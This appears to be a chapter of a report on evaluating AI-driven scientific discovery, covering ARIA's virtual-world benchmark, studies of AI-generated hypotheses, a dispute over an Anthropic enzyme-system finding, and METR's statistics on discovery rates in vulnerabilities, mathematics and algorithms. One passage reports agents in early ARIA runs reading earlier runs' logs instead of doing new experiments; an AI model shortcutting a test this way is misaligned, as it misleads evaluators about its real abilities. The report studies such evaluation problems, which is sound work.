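Reviewers would struggle to notice these faults. Luo and colleagues had a language model look for them, and it classified 51% of papers correctly when it saw only the paper, which is about chance. When it also had the system's logs and code, it classified 74% correctly. Human referees might do better, but they usually see only the paper too. Acceptance at a conference is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that an automated paper is sound, and evaluators should ask for the logs before counting one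 as verified.

### ARIA's hidden rules

An evaluator who already knows the answer can avoid most of these difficulties. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes such a test by ARIA, a British research funding agency. ARIA built five virtual worlds, for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships, each with about five rules unlike those of the real world. A model can't recall these rules from its training, so it has to find them by experiment.

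The agent system, called Albert, gives each part of the work to a separate agent:

1. An explorer makes some first observations with the world's instruments, of which there are three to six.
2. A theorist proposes several hypotheses and experiments to test them.
3. A director picks one.
4. A technician carries it out.
5. The theorist, director and technician repeat their steps until the director submits a theory or 24 hours have passed.

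In June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found all five chemistry rules and all but one of the causal rules. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash found every causal rule but only two of the chemistry rules. Neither model found more than three of the five rules in any of ecology, physics or genetics. GPT-5.5 therefore found at most about 18 of roughly 25 rules. ARIA saw a large improvement over models from six months earlier, and stronger models have come out since, so these scores are already out of date.

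The scoring is generous because ARIA counted only the best of each model's three runs in each world and didn't subtract points for false rules. A theory with three true rules and three false ones scores the same as one with just the three true rules. In real research, nobody has the list of true rules, so someone would have to test all six. Rowstron and Chadha plan to penalize false claims in future versions.

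In early runs, some agents that could see the logs of previous attempts read them instead of doing new experiments. This would be sensible in a real laboratory, but it meant that the runs were no longer independent, so ARIA had to isolate each run to get meaningful scores. Any claim that a system rediscovered a result on its own requires the same precaution.

In a second test, the models mixed 40 imaginary compounds to make the best possible material. Measurements were noisy, and each experiment after the first 15 reduced the score. When the models could write code, Gemini 3.1 made better materials on average than the others, but it ran about 159 experiments, compared with 35 for GPT-5.4. Which is more productive depends on how much time and money each experiment takes. The better material may be worth the extra experiments if they are cheap simulations, but in a real laboratory 124 more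 experiments could take months.

### Ideas before and after execution

Counting ideas is much easier than counting results, since a language model can write hundreds of ideas in an hour. The best evidence against counting ideas comes from an experiment by Chenglei Si and co-authors, which *AI for Auto-Research* cites. In an earlier study by Si's team, experts had rated AI-generated research ideas as more novel than ideas from human researchers. In 2025 the team tested what happened when people carried out such ideas. They randomly assigned ideas to 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours on the experiments and wrote a short paper. Other experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

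Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty and expected effectiveness. The AI ideas lost their initial lead, and on many measures the human ideas ended up ahead. The study covered only research on language models, and the AI ideas came from a model that is now old, so the gap has probably changed. But the study shows that an expert's first impression can be biased in favour of AI ideas, so evaluators should wait for results.

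*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, a much larger survey from 2026, asked scientists to rate AI-generated hypotheses in their own specialities. Researchers took the central puzzle and background from preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, removed the original hypotheses, and had 26 language models propose their own. Each preprint's authors then rated five of the models' hypotheses for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their own willingness to pursue them. The survey collected 25,139 usable sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists.

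Authors know their subject better than any outside judge, but they were more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own work, although they rated those as less novel. Highly cited scientists were less willing to pursue AI hypotheses even when they rated them just as highly. A count of the ideas that scientists want to pursue would therefore partly measure how familiar the ideas are and how senior the scientists are.

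Using AI judges instead would be worse. No model's ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with the authors' ratings on any measure. The AI judges also rated AI hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own. On a nine-point scale, one model rated the AI hypotheses 7.30 and the authors' 6.20, and another rated them 6.67 and 4.36. A developer who used such a judge to identify "novel findings" would inflate the AI side of a throughput ratio.

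The survey also found that AI systems rarely predict that an expected effect is absent, for example that a gene has no influence on a disease. Human authors made such predictions in only 0.8% of papers, but every model made them far less often. In 90.6% of the cases where human authors had proposed such a hypothesis, no model did. Showing that an effect is absent is also a verified result and can save colleagues years of work, so a count limited to positive findings would miss part of what human researchers contribute.

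### The enzyme system that 950 agents found

A dispute in September 2026 shows how much a count of findings can depend on credit and human guidance. On 23 September, Anthropic announced the first discovery from a molecular biology laboratory it had opened earlier that year. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, explains that Claude agents study biological problems there and human scientists run experiments on what the agents report. About 950 agents searched for 21 hours and picked out a repeating pattern of DNA around a known enzyme. Anthropic said that nobody had catalogued the pattern before and compared the find to the one that led to CRISPR, a gene-editing technology based on repeating DNA in bacteria.

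As of early October, the system's function was unknown. The biologist Lucas Harrington argued that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what the cluster does. This seems like the right standard for a new biological mechanism. But narrowing about 200,000 candidates to a few worth testing is also useful, and an evaluator can count it separately.

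Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, then said that his team had already found the same system. He says he described it in 2022 and had shared the data with Claude, according to Martínez Ron's *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le ha robado sus ideas* (2026). The work was unpublished. He also questioned whether the AI had made the discovery independently, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

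Mestre wondered whether Anthropic's team had learned from his conversations with Claude. *Media Monitor* reports that Anthropic denied this and that Mestre decided to stop using Claude anyway.

Both accounts could be true, because two groups can find the same pattern in public DNA databases independently. The count would still depend on the question:

| What the evaluator counts | AI findings |
|---|---|
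| Patterns worth testing in a laboratory | 1 |
| Biological systems with a known function | 0 as of early October |
| Patterns that no person had found before | 0 if Mestre is right, otherwise 1 |
| Patterns found without human guidance | Unknown |

In a similar case, Kosmos matched an unpublished finding about cooling in mouse brains, and its developers classed the result as a reproduction. By the same rule, Anthropic's result would be a reproduction if Mestre's account is correct. A count of public knowledge would instead add one candidate, whoever found it first, because the Copenhagen work was unpublished and Anthropic's announcement made the pattern public. For a throughput ratio, it is probably fairest to credit both groups and give the date of each find.

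Repeating a search with an older model could resolve some of the uncertainty. Kosmos's developers did this for a finding that already existed as a preprint, using models trained before the preprint appeared, and got the same main results. Anthropic could do the same with a model whose training ended before Mestre's conversations with Claude. That would test whether the model had learned the answer, but not whether people had steered it. To determine whether they had, outsiders would need the prompts, the agents' logs and a record of who decided to search around this enzyme and who picked this pattern from the candidates.

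The 21 hours are also a poor basis for calculating a rate of discovery. They cover about 20,000 agent-hours of searching but not the months spent setting up the laboratory or the experiments still needed to find out what the system does. If those experiments take six months, a search of 21 days instead of 21 hours would increase the total time for the search and experiments by only about 11%.

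## Testing whether a field's overall discovery rate has changed

One can count every new result in a field, whoever found it, and test whether the total is growing faster than before. Disputes over credit, like the one about the enzyme system, then matter much less. This aggregate method captures AI's contribution both when it assists researchers and when it works alone. It measures what reaches the public, whereas controlled trials such as *FrontierMath Erdős* measure what a system can do. The aggregate method can't show by itself that AI caused a change.

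The most extensive attempt so far is *How much has discovery accelerated?*, METR's survey from August 2026. METR had agents collect every public series of discoveries it could find, audited their work, and looked for changes in slope around January 2026, when it thought AI's effects might plausibly start to be visible. In what it calls "very loose observations", METR found that reports of software vulnerabilities had risen sharply, mathematics had probably sped up somewhat, and the efficiency of algorithms showed no clear change.

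### Software vulnerabilities

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. Publicly known ones usually get an entry, called a CVE, in a shared catalogue. The 2026 counts cover only part of the year, so they have to be scaled up before anyone compares them with 2025:

*annualized count = count so far × 365 ÷ days elapsed*

The developers of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, disclosed nine vulnerabilities in 2025 and 36 by 24 June 2026, the 175th day of the year. That is an annualized 75, or about eight times the 2025 figure. The same calculation for the other projects in the survey gives:

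| Project | 2025 | 2026 so far | Annualized | Ratio to 2025 | Marked as AI finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 75 | 8.3 | 42% |
| OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 66 | 10.9 | 46% |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 578 | 2.8 | 11% |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 3,154 | 2.5 | 1.3% |

The two largest ratios are the least precise because they divide by very small numbers. Six disclosures in a year are consistent with an underlying rate of about 2 to 13 a year, so the true ratio for OpenSSL could be as high as 30 or as low as 5, which would still be a very large change.

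The 15 AI-marked entries account for only part of the rise. Without them, cURL's annualized rate is still nearly five times that of 2025. Some finders may be using AI without saying so, and others may be searching harder. The marks are also weak evidence of AI use, since 14 of the 15 record only that the finder works for an AI security company.

METR reports that severe vulnerabilities have generally risen less than minor ones. cURL is an exception, with vulnerabilities rated above "low" rising from two in all of 2025 to 14 in less than half of 2026. Even where severe vulnerabilities rise less than the total, the increase can be large. Epoch AI (2026) counts around 1,550 high- and critical-severity CVEs from notable organizations in June, more than three times the highest monthly figure before Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos Preview model in April.

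The security company VulnCheck found that the number of reported vulnerabilities (CVEs) grew by 45% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while the number known to have been exploited grew by only 10%. The ratio of exploited to reported vulnerabilities therefore fell by about a quarter. This may mean that many of the new finds are of little use to attackers, but it is too early to say, because exploitation often comes months or years after disclosure.

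### Lists of mathematical problems

For mathematics, METR used lists of problems that existed before AI systems could solve anything on them. Most of these lists are too short or too difficult to show a change. Hilbert's problems, which METR splits into 28 parts, have 12 dated solutions, the last from 1998. The Open Problems Project, a list of 78 questions in computational geometry, has 17 solutions. Thirteen of these came by 2010, and the recent pace is slower than the early one.

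Two lists gave some sign of acceleration by August. On Stephen Smale's 1998 list of eighteen problems for the next century, Levent Alpöge and Claude settled the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse, by finding a counterexample. On Ben Green's list of 100 open problems, three fell after Green's December 2025 revision:

- Liam Price and GPT-5.4 Pro answered Problem 44 in the negative.
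- OpenAI's Astra answered half of Problem 100 by constructing a group that finite permutations can't approximate. It was one of OpenAI's ten results of 1 August.
- Ma, Tang and Xu (2026), in *Almost Affine Invariance Over Prime Fields*, solved Problem 90, which asks how many simple transformations can leave a set almost unchanged at the same time. METR doesn't attribute this one to AI.

The Erdős problems are far more numerous, but the data on when they were solved is poor. METR's rough reconstruction shows a rise in solutions in 2024 and another in 2026, when AI is credited in many of them. METR has no good explanation for the first rise, so AI may not account for all of the second.

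### Seven measures of algorithms

An algorithm improves when it does the same job with less time or memory, or gets a better answer with the same resources. METR compiled seven series with long histories:

| Series | What people try to improve | State in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| nanoGPT | Time to train a small language model | Regular progress since September 2025, five AI contributions |
| CIFAR-10 | Time to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy | An AI system cut the 2.59-second record by 23% |
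| Hutter Prize | Compressed size of a gigabyte of Wikipedia | No new record since October 2023 |
| Gurobi | Speed of a commercial optimization solver | Gains of 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% in 2022–2025 |
| MIPLIB | Best known answers to a library of optimization problems | Largest waves of progress in 2019 and 2020 |
| Stockfish | Strength of a chess engine on fixed hardware | About 50 rating points a year since 2013 |
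| Matrix multiplication | Proven upper bound on the exponent | Six improvements after 2010, only 0.0024 in total |

None of the other fields showed a change comparable to the one in vulnerabilities, but some had so little recent data that they could hardly have shown one. Gurobi publishes one figure a year and its latest was from 2025, and nobody had won the Hutter Prize for almost three years. Stockfish provides better evidence because a third party plays every development version 20,000 times against the same opponent. Its developers have credited a language model in only one change to the engine, and that change made it 0.6% faster.

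The entry for matrix multiplication is out of date. OpenAI's October proof lowered the bound to 2.25, a drop about 50 times as large as those six improvements combined. Shpilka (2026) wrote up the result within three weeks in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. On 24 November, OpenAI released a 111-page, partly machine-checked proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4, as Maier (2026) describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. The series can't fall any further, so a future analyst should drop it instead of recording years without progress.

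This case also shows why the size of improvements matters as well as their number. The exponent improved twice in 2026, compared with an earlier average of about 0.4 times a year. At the old rate, a year with at least two improvements has roughly a 5% chance, which is borderline evidence that the rate has changed. The change is unmistakable in a graph of the exponent itself.

The other six series measure software that people run, and a theoretical breakthrough may not affect them. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science from the October release, including faster methods for multiplying integers and for Fourier transforms, which split a signal into frequencies. Aaronson doesn't expect anyone to deploy the Fourier method soon, because the gain only becomes noticeable for absurdly large inputs. So "algorithms" is too broad a category to judge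 as a whole. Proven limits had improved dramatically by December, but that doesn't show whether everyday programs had become faster.

### Why fields might differ

METR offers four candidate explanations for the uneven pattern, without choosing between them:

1. People may have spent far more on searching for vulnerabilities than on other kinds of discovery.
2. Language models may be better at some kinds of discovery than others, because of their training or the nature of the problems.
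3. Organizations may keep more of their discoveries secret in some fields.
4. Poor records may hide an acceleration in some fields.

The spending explanation fits the vulnerability data well. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in Mythos Preview credits for finding and fixing flaws, and The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs* notes that the surge in severe reports coincided with that model's release. Anthropic's programme reportedly found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical vulnerabilities, some still unpublished.

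Ease of checking does not by itself explain the difference between vulnerabilities and optimization, because a program's speed is also easy to check. METR finds it "somewhat of a puzzle" that cheap search methods like TTT-Discover had not sped up optimization as a whole. One possible explanation is that people had already spent years tuning Stockfish and the standard solvers, whereas nobody had searched most of the world's code very carefully.

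Secrecy is most plausible for the algorithms used to build AI, because a faster training method is worth a lot to the company that finds it, and less if competitors learn of it. Companies sometimes mention the effects. Google DeepMind said in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had sped up one important calculation by 23% and cut the training time of its Gemini model by 1%, and OpenAI credited work by GPT-5.6 Sol with an efficiency gain of more than 15% in generating text. Anthropic has also restricted how much its public Fable 5 model helps with frontier AI development, which may slow discoveries by outsiders. If secrecy is the explanation, the flat public series are weak evidence of progress inside the companies, and internal records would be better evidence, such as how a company's pretraining loss changes over time.

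### A test on Green's list

Whether a change of slope is real or just a lucky year is a statistical question. Green's list is a good example because it has a steady history. METR counts 13 dated solutions in the seven years from 2019 to 2025, or 1.86 a year. By mid-August 2026, after 0.62 of a year, one would have expected:

*1.86 × 0.62 = 1.15 solutions*

There were three. If solutions arrive independently at a constant average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of exactly *k* solutions when μ are expected is:

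*P(k) = e^(−μ) × μ^k ÷ k!*

With μ = 1.15, the chance of no solutions is 32%, of one 36% and of two 21%. These add up to 89%, so the chance of three or more is about 11%. The usual standard requires a chance below 5%, so three solutions are not enough to conclude that the rate has changed.

The 11% is, if anything, too low. The old rate is estimated from 13 solutions, and allowing for the uncertainty in that estimate raises the chance to about 14%. Astra also answered only half of Problem 100. If only complete solutions count, there were two, and the chance is 32%. The standard for counting a solution also differs slightly between the two periods, because Green had marked the 13 older solutions on the list but hadn't yet marked the new ones.

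This result doesn't show that the rate stayed the same. With so little data, the count had to reach four to pass the test. Even if the true rate had doubled, the chance of four or more solutions by mid-August would have been only about 20%.

### How long it takes to detect a change

An evaluator can calculate in advance how long a series must run for the test to be useful. The required length depends on the test's level, which is the accepted chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed (here 5%), and its power, which is the chance of detecting a real change of a given size (here 80%).

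For a doubling, the period has to be long enough to expect about nine results at the old rate. The evaluator then announces a change if there are 15 or more. At the old rate this happens about 4% of the time, and at twice the old rate, with 18 expected, it happens about 79% of the time. Dividing nine by the yearly rate gives the waiting time, which is 4.5 years at two results a year and about two months at fifty. Other changes need more or fewer results:

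| True change in rate | Results expected at the old rate | Wait at 2 a year | Wait at 50 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 31 | 15 years | 7 months |
| 2 times | 9 | 4.5 years | 2 months |
| 3 times | 3 | 1.5 years | 3 weeks |
| 10 times | 0.3 | 2 months | 2 days |

A moderate change therefore takes a very long time to show up in lists of famous problems, and only a dramatic one shows up quickly. A series with dozens of results a year is better for early warning, even if the results are less important.

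These waits assume that results arrive one at a time, but they often come in batches. Microsoft publishes its fixes monthly, and OpenAI released results on 372 problems in one day. A single cause can also produce many results. *You can't bug fix your way out of the vulnpocalypse*, a post by an Anthropic employee, describes an old program in which two kinds of mistake made up at least 90% of the vulnerabilities. If results come in independent batches of four, the evaluator has to wait long enough to expect nine batches, or 36 results, which takes four times as long.

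Running more tests also raises the chance of a false alarm. If an evaluator tests seven independent series at the 5% level and nothing has changed in any of them, there is a 30% chance that at least one will appear to have sped up. Testing the same series every month and stopping at the first positive result has a similar effect. It is best to choose the series, the expected date of the change and the test dates beforehand.

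### Repeating the test with the autumn's results

At the old rate, 1.73 solutions to problems on Green's list would be expected by 5 December 2026, when 0.93 of the year had passed. If nobody had solved any more of the problems since August, the evidence that the rate had changed would be weaker than it was then, because the same three solutions would be spread over a longer time.

| Solutions on Green's list in 2026 | Chance of at least this many by 5 December |
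|---|---|
| 3 | 25% |
| 4 | 10% |
| 5 | 3% |

Two more solutions would therefore be enough to pass the test, and they may well exist. The October release has 37 groups of results in combinatorics, several of them in additive combinatorics and discrete geometry, which Green's list also covers. But the release doesn't use Green's numbering, so a specialist would have to match the results to the problems and check that they answer the questions as posed. *OpenFrontiers*, also from October, includes Problems 9(iii), 15 and 94 in its collection of open problems. If several solutions come from the one release, they are a batch, and the percentages in the table will overstate the evidence.

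The problems on Smale's list are clearly being solved faster than before. People solved four of the eighteen between 1998 and the end of 2025, or one every seven years. At that rate, the chance of at least one solution by mid-August 2026, when the Jacobian conjecture had been settled, was about 8%. Since then AI systems have helped to settle at least two more. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) describes OpenAI's announcement on 8 September that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. The old rate predicts 0.13 solutions in 0.93 of a year, and the chance of three or more is about 0.04%, or about 0.1% after allowing for uncertainty in that rate.

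The Navier–Stokes announcement started an argument over how much credit belonged to people and how much to machines. An advantage of the aggregate method is that its count doesn't depend on how that argument is settled. Leaving the problem out would raise the chance to 0.8%, still well below 5%.

METR chose its lists in August, before the two largest results, which makes the test fairer than if someone had picked Smale's list in December, knowing what AI had solved. However, the Riemann hypothesis is on Hilbert's list, Smale's list and the list of Millennium Prize problems, and the Navier–Stokes problem is on the last two. The lists are therefore not independent evidence, and adding their totals would count one proof up to three times. The test also shows only that the rate has changed, and it changed partly because companies aimed powerful systems at famous problems.

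### Dates of recording

A statistically convincing change in the discovery rate can still come from how people collect the data. Databases often list the date when someone recorded a result, which can be much later than its discovery. Thomas Bloom warns on the Erdős problems website that a problem's status may change "weeks, months, or decades" after its solution, and that the timing of these changes has no meaning beyond the site. METR instead used the year of the paper cited on the site, and still calls its result very weak evidence.

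When discoveries start reaching a database sooner, the discovery rate can seem to rise even if it hasn't. Suppose a field makes ten discoveries a year, and each takes two years to reach the database. If better search tools cut that delay to one year over the course of a single year, the database will gain 20 entries that year. The discovery rate will seem to double and then fall back, although it stayed at ten a year throughout. AI literature search probably had a similar effect on the record of solved Erdős problems in late 2025.

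Long delays can also hide a real acceleration, because the most recent discoveries are missing from the data, so the slower growth in known exploited vulnerabilities is not yet reassuring. Researchers can correct for this by dating each result to when the finder first wrote it down or reported it, and by leaving out recent months that are still incomplete.

### Changed spending on search

If people spend eight times as much looking for vulnerabilities and find eight times as many, the discovery rate has risen but research productivity has not. A better tool used with the same effort could produce the same total. An evaluator should therefore record spending or hours searched, or at least look for projects where effort stayed roughly constant.

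Discovery rates have jumped suddenly before. *You can't bug fix your way out of the vulnpocalypse* describes what happened when fuzzing, which tests a program automatically with huge numbers of unusual inputs, became good enough to find flaws in almost any program that reads complicated files. Past discovery rates stopped being a guide to how many flaws existed, because they had reflected what people could find with the tools they had. The baseline for a mathematical list also reflects the tools people had.

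### Counts of papers

The number of new combinatorics papers on arXiv, the main site where mathematicians post preprints, rose from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July. The monthly average in 2025 was 368, so the doubling happened within about six months. With this many papers, the change is far too large to be chance.

A rise in submissions doesn't show that discoveries have increased, because AI makes it faster to write up a result, split it into several papers, or produce a paper with nothing new in it. OpenAI's October release averaged nearly two manuscripts per problem, so counting papers would have given nearly twice as many advances. METR uses submissions only as a starting point. Researchers could learn more from submissions by giving referees a random sample of papers from before and after the rise, with the dates hidden, and asking how many contain a result worth publishing.

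### Lists that change

If a list of open problems grows, mathematicians will solve more of them each year even if they work no faster. If they solve 2% of the open problems each year, they will solve ten from a list of 500 and twenty from a list of 1,000. According to Quanta Magazine, Bloom kept adding problems to his website, so the number of solutions there would probably have risen even without AI. Dividing the number of solutions by the number of open problems helps only if the new problems are about as hard as the old ones.

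Following only the problems that were on the list at a fixed date is safer, but it requires knowing when each problem was added, which METR couldn't find out for the Open Problems Project. Green also revises his list, and *Ben Green's website* dates the current version to January 2026, a month after the one METR used. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) avoids this difficulty by publishing dated editions, the latest from 6 October, and keeping solved problems at their original ranks. However, only 148 of the 500 entries have a separately dated note on whether the problem is still open, so some may have been solved before the count began.

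Lists that people compile from memory have a subtler bias. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, which tried to estimate how long conjectures usually stay open, warns that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it. This bias makes the past look more productive than it was and would hide part of a recent acceleration. A list written before the period begins, such as Smale's, doesn't have this bias.

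## Judging whether a faster rate will last

A field's discovery rate can jump and then fall back, so evaluators who detect a rise still have to judge how long it will last. Suppose a field has 1,000 open problems, researchers pose 50 new ones a year, and a new AI system can solve 60% of the existing problems and 60% of the new ones. It solves 630 problems in its first year. After that, it can solve only newly posed problems, at a rate of 30 a year. If people solve 20 a year throughout, the throughput ratio is 31.5 in the first year and 1.5 in every later year.

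The 600 old problems can be solved only once, so only the 30 a year are a lasting gain. A burst can also end because AI speeds up only part of the work and the rest, often the checking, can't keep up. Running out of old problems makes the rate fall back, whereas a bottleneck usually holds it at a new, higher level.

### The apple-picking model

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares research to a person and a robot picking apples from the same tree. The apples are possible improvements, such as ways to make an algorithm faster. The robot is cheap and quick, but it reaches only the lower branches, which hold a share λ (lambda) of the apples. The person is slower but can reach every apple.

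Both search at random, so each finds apples at a pace proportional to the number still within reach. This gives:

*share remaining = λ × e^(−h − a) + (1 − λ) × e^(−h)*

Here *h* is the spending on people multiplied by the rate at which they find improvements per dollar, and *a* is the same product for agents. The first term covers the improvements that both people and agents can reach, and the second covers those that only people can reach. More spending on agents shrinks the first term towards zero but doesn't affect the second, so agents working alone always leave at least 1 − λ.

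Take λ = 0.6 and agents that search ten times as fast as people per dollar, on a problem nobody has worked on. At first, a dollar spent on agents finds six times as many improvements as a dollar spent on people (ten times the speed, on 60% of the improvements). This advantage shrinks as the agents use up what they can reach. People become the better buy once the improvements within the agents' reach are less than a tenth of all that remain. At that point the 0.4 out of reach makes up nine-tenths of the total, so the total is:

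*0.4 ÷ 0.9 = 0.44*

The first run therefore cuts the total remaining improvement from 1 to 0.44, because it reduces the part within reach from 0.6 to 0.044, a factor of 13.5. A second run with the same budget reduces that part by the same factor again, to 0.003, but so little was left to find that the total falls only to 0.40.

| Spending | Remaining before | Remaining after | Gain | Human spending needed for the same gain |
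|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent run | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 3.1 times the cost of the run |
| Second agent run | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.4 times |
| People instead of a second run | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 1 |

Multiplying the output of the first run by the number of later runs would greatly overestimate the agents' total output. Human-equivalent time can't be multiplied this way either. Cunningham and Shetty estimated, very loosely, that the agents of March 2026 could improve a well-studied algorithm by as much as a professional could in about a week (elsewhere they put it at about a month). They warned that running an agent twice doesn't give two weeks of work, which still applies even though those agents are now out of date.

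After the harvest, people still find the same percentage of the remaining improvements per dollar, but only 44% as many as before, because the agents have already found the rest. On a fixed list, a harvest therefore lowers human output and raises the throughput ratio, even though people are no worse at research. This is another reason to take the human baseline from the years before AI use became common.

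The model is deliberately simple. It leaves out the help AI gives human researchers and assumes that nobody can direct a search towards the promising branches. Cunningham and Shetty aren't sure whether directed search would change the conclusions much.

### What puts more within reach

λ depends on both the AI system and the problem. A stronger language model raises it, and so does a better harness, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. λ is also higher where agents can test an idea cheaply and quickly. In the nanoGPT speedrun, the contest to train a small language model in the least time, one AI contribution replaced slow loops with library calls and saved about 1.2%. Another merged two operations and saved about 0.9%. Muon, a training method that came from original human research, saved 21%. By spring 2026, agents had contributed nothing comparable.

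Choosing problems that suit an AI agent helps it find the results within its reach sooner, but doesn't put more results within its reach. In *Claude-shaped science*, the physicist Matthew Schwartz (2026) describes letting Claude look for problems that suited its abilities instead of pushing it towards the ones he had in mind. Claude found connections to ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. Many were correct but scientifically unremarkable until specialists steered the work towards questions they cared about.

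New AI systems can make a series of one-time gains look like steady growth. Suppose the next system reaches 80% of the improvements and the one after it 90%, and each runs until people become more cost-effective. What remains falls from 0.44 to 0.22 and then to 0.11. Because each system halves what the previous one left, a graph of percentage progress shows regular, equal steps.

Real data would look smoother than this. Cunningham and Shetty give three reasons:

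- Companies release models often and update their harnesses constantly.
- Human discoveries open up new improvements that agents can reach.
- People also use language models as assistants, which speeds up human work between the jumps.

A year or two of smooth growth is therefore weak evidence that the pace of discovery would hold if AI systems stopped improving. Forecasting the rate requires forecasting λ, which may depend on how much AI speeds up AI research.

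### How well mathematics fits

Terence Tao has compared AI tools to jumping machines let loose in a mountain range, where they cleared all the lowest walls. Cunningham and Shetty quote him as expecting that "a few more will be breached" at the next big advance.

In the controlled trial on Thomas Bloom's 68 conjectures, GPT-6 Astra solved three problems on its first pass. Further attempts, at about five times the cost, solved only two more, and repeated attempts at 56 others all failed. There looks to be a fairly sharp boundary between the problems the system could solve and those it couldn't.

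OpenAI's October release was also a jump that came with a new AI model, but "a few more" was much too low. The release claimed advances on 372 problems, and the autumn's other results included two of the most famous problems in mathematics. The apple-picking model can accommodate this, because a low apple is one that is easy for the agent, however hard people have found it, but λ must have risen a great deal. If a higher λ can explain any success afterwards, the model is hard to refute. It makes a testable prediction only if someone estimates λ before the next run.

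Two features of the autumn results fit the formula less well. About 100 of the October results solved special cases, which later attempts can build on, although Tao said that AI tools either succeed or fail and are bad at partial progress. The set of problems also isn't fixed. One October proof relies on two others from the same batch, and mathematicians applied the ideas behind the unit-distance result to other problems within days. If each result brings others within reach, a run of results can last much longer than the formula implies.

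The evidence from the autumn therefore supports the idea that progress comes in jumps. It doesn't yet show whether the rate falls back between jumps, because only about two months passed between the October release and early December.

### Jones's bottleneck model

Even with an unlimited supply of problems, a field can only go as fast as its slow steps allow. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models research as a set of tasks and asks how much faster the whole becomes when AI takes over some of them. The answer depends on three quantities:

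- the share of tasks that AI performs
- how productive AI is at those tasks
- how strongly the slow tasks hold back the rest, which is the strength of the bottlenecks

The simplest case is a project of 100 days, of which 80 go on reading, coding and writing and 20 on an experiment. If AI makes the 80 days' work instantaneous, the project still takes 20 days, so it is five times as fast. No improvement in AI's speed at the same tasks can raise that figure. In general:

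*speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − s + s ÷ k)*

where *s* is the share of the time that AI affects and *k* is how many times faster it makes that part. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | AI ten times as fast | AI instantaneous |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

Increasing the share of tasks AI can do from 80% to 90% raises the limit more than any gain in speed on the original 80% could. Jones also concludes that, for a large acceleration, the range of tasks AI can do matters more than exceptional performance on a few.

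His model expresses the strength of bottlenecks as a number θ (theta), which determines the kind of average used to combine the output of separate tasks into overall progress. At θ = 1 it is the ordinary average, which a single very productive task can raise greatly. At θ = −1, which corresponds to Amdahl's law, it is the harmonic mean, which the lowest values dominate. If a project has two equally important tasks and one becomes a million times as productive, the ordinary average rises about 500,000-fold, but the harmonic mean only doubles.

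Jones cites a study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields that puts θ at about −1 for the median field. The study compared teams made up of different people, so applying its result to AI is an extrapolation. He also argues, more intuitively, that computers do in a minute a calculation that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't sped up by nearly as much.

The limit of five also assumes that nobody moves the money saved on the automated tasks to the remaining ones, whereas researchers in Jones's model do. If the 80 days' work becomes free as well as instantaneous, the same budget can pay for five times as many people and instruments on the experiment. If that cuts the 20 days to four, the project is 25 times as fast. So the limit for this project is five if money can't speed up the experiment, for example because it has to wait for cells to grow, and 25 if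 five times the money makes the experiment five times as fast.

Jones calculates some limits for research in general, allowing for this movement of money and taking θ as −1. Machines and other non-labour inputs account for about a third of research spending. Making all of them infinitely productive would raise the rate of progress 2.25-fold, and making only half of them infinitely productive would raise it 1.44-fold. A tenfold acceleration would require AI to take over about half of the tasks that people now do, even if it were infinitely good at them. These are initial gains, and later gains are smaller if ideas get harder to find as a field advances.

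Jones is also a lead author of Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), which analyses about 207,000 research sessions. According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), the report estimates that research output in statistics and computer science would roughly double with current AI abilities and rise at most 15- or 16-fold if AI did every non-physical step. The report presents these figures as scenarios that depend on its assumptions, not as forecasts.

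### A growing backlog of ideas

If AI speeds up thinking more than testing, untested ideas should pile up. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years.

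The scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week on average. In a 40-hour week, that means doing 40 hours' work in 33, a speed-up of about 1.2. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 46% of those who saved time spent more than a quarter of it checking AI output. If someone saves seven hours but spends a quarter of them on checking, the speed-up falls to about 1.15.

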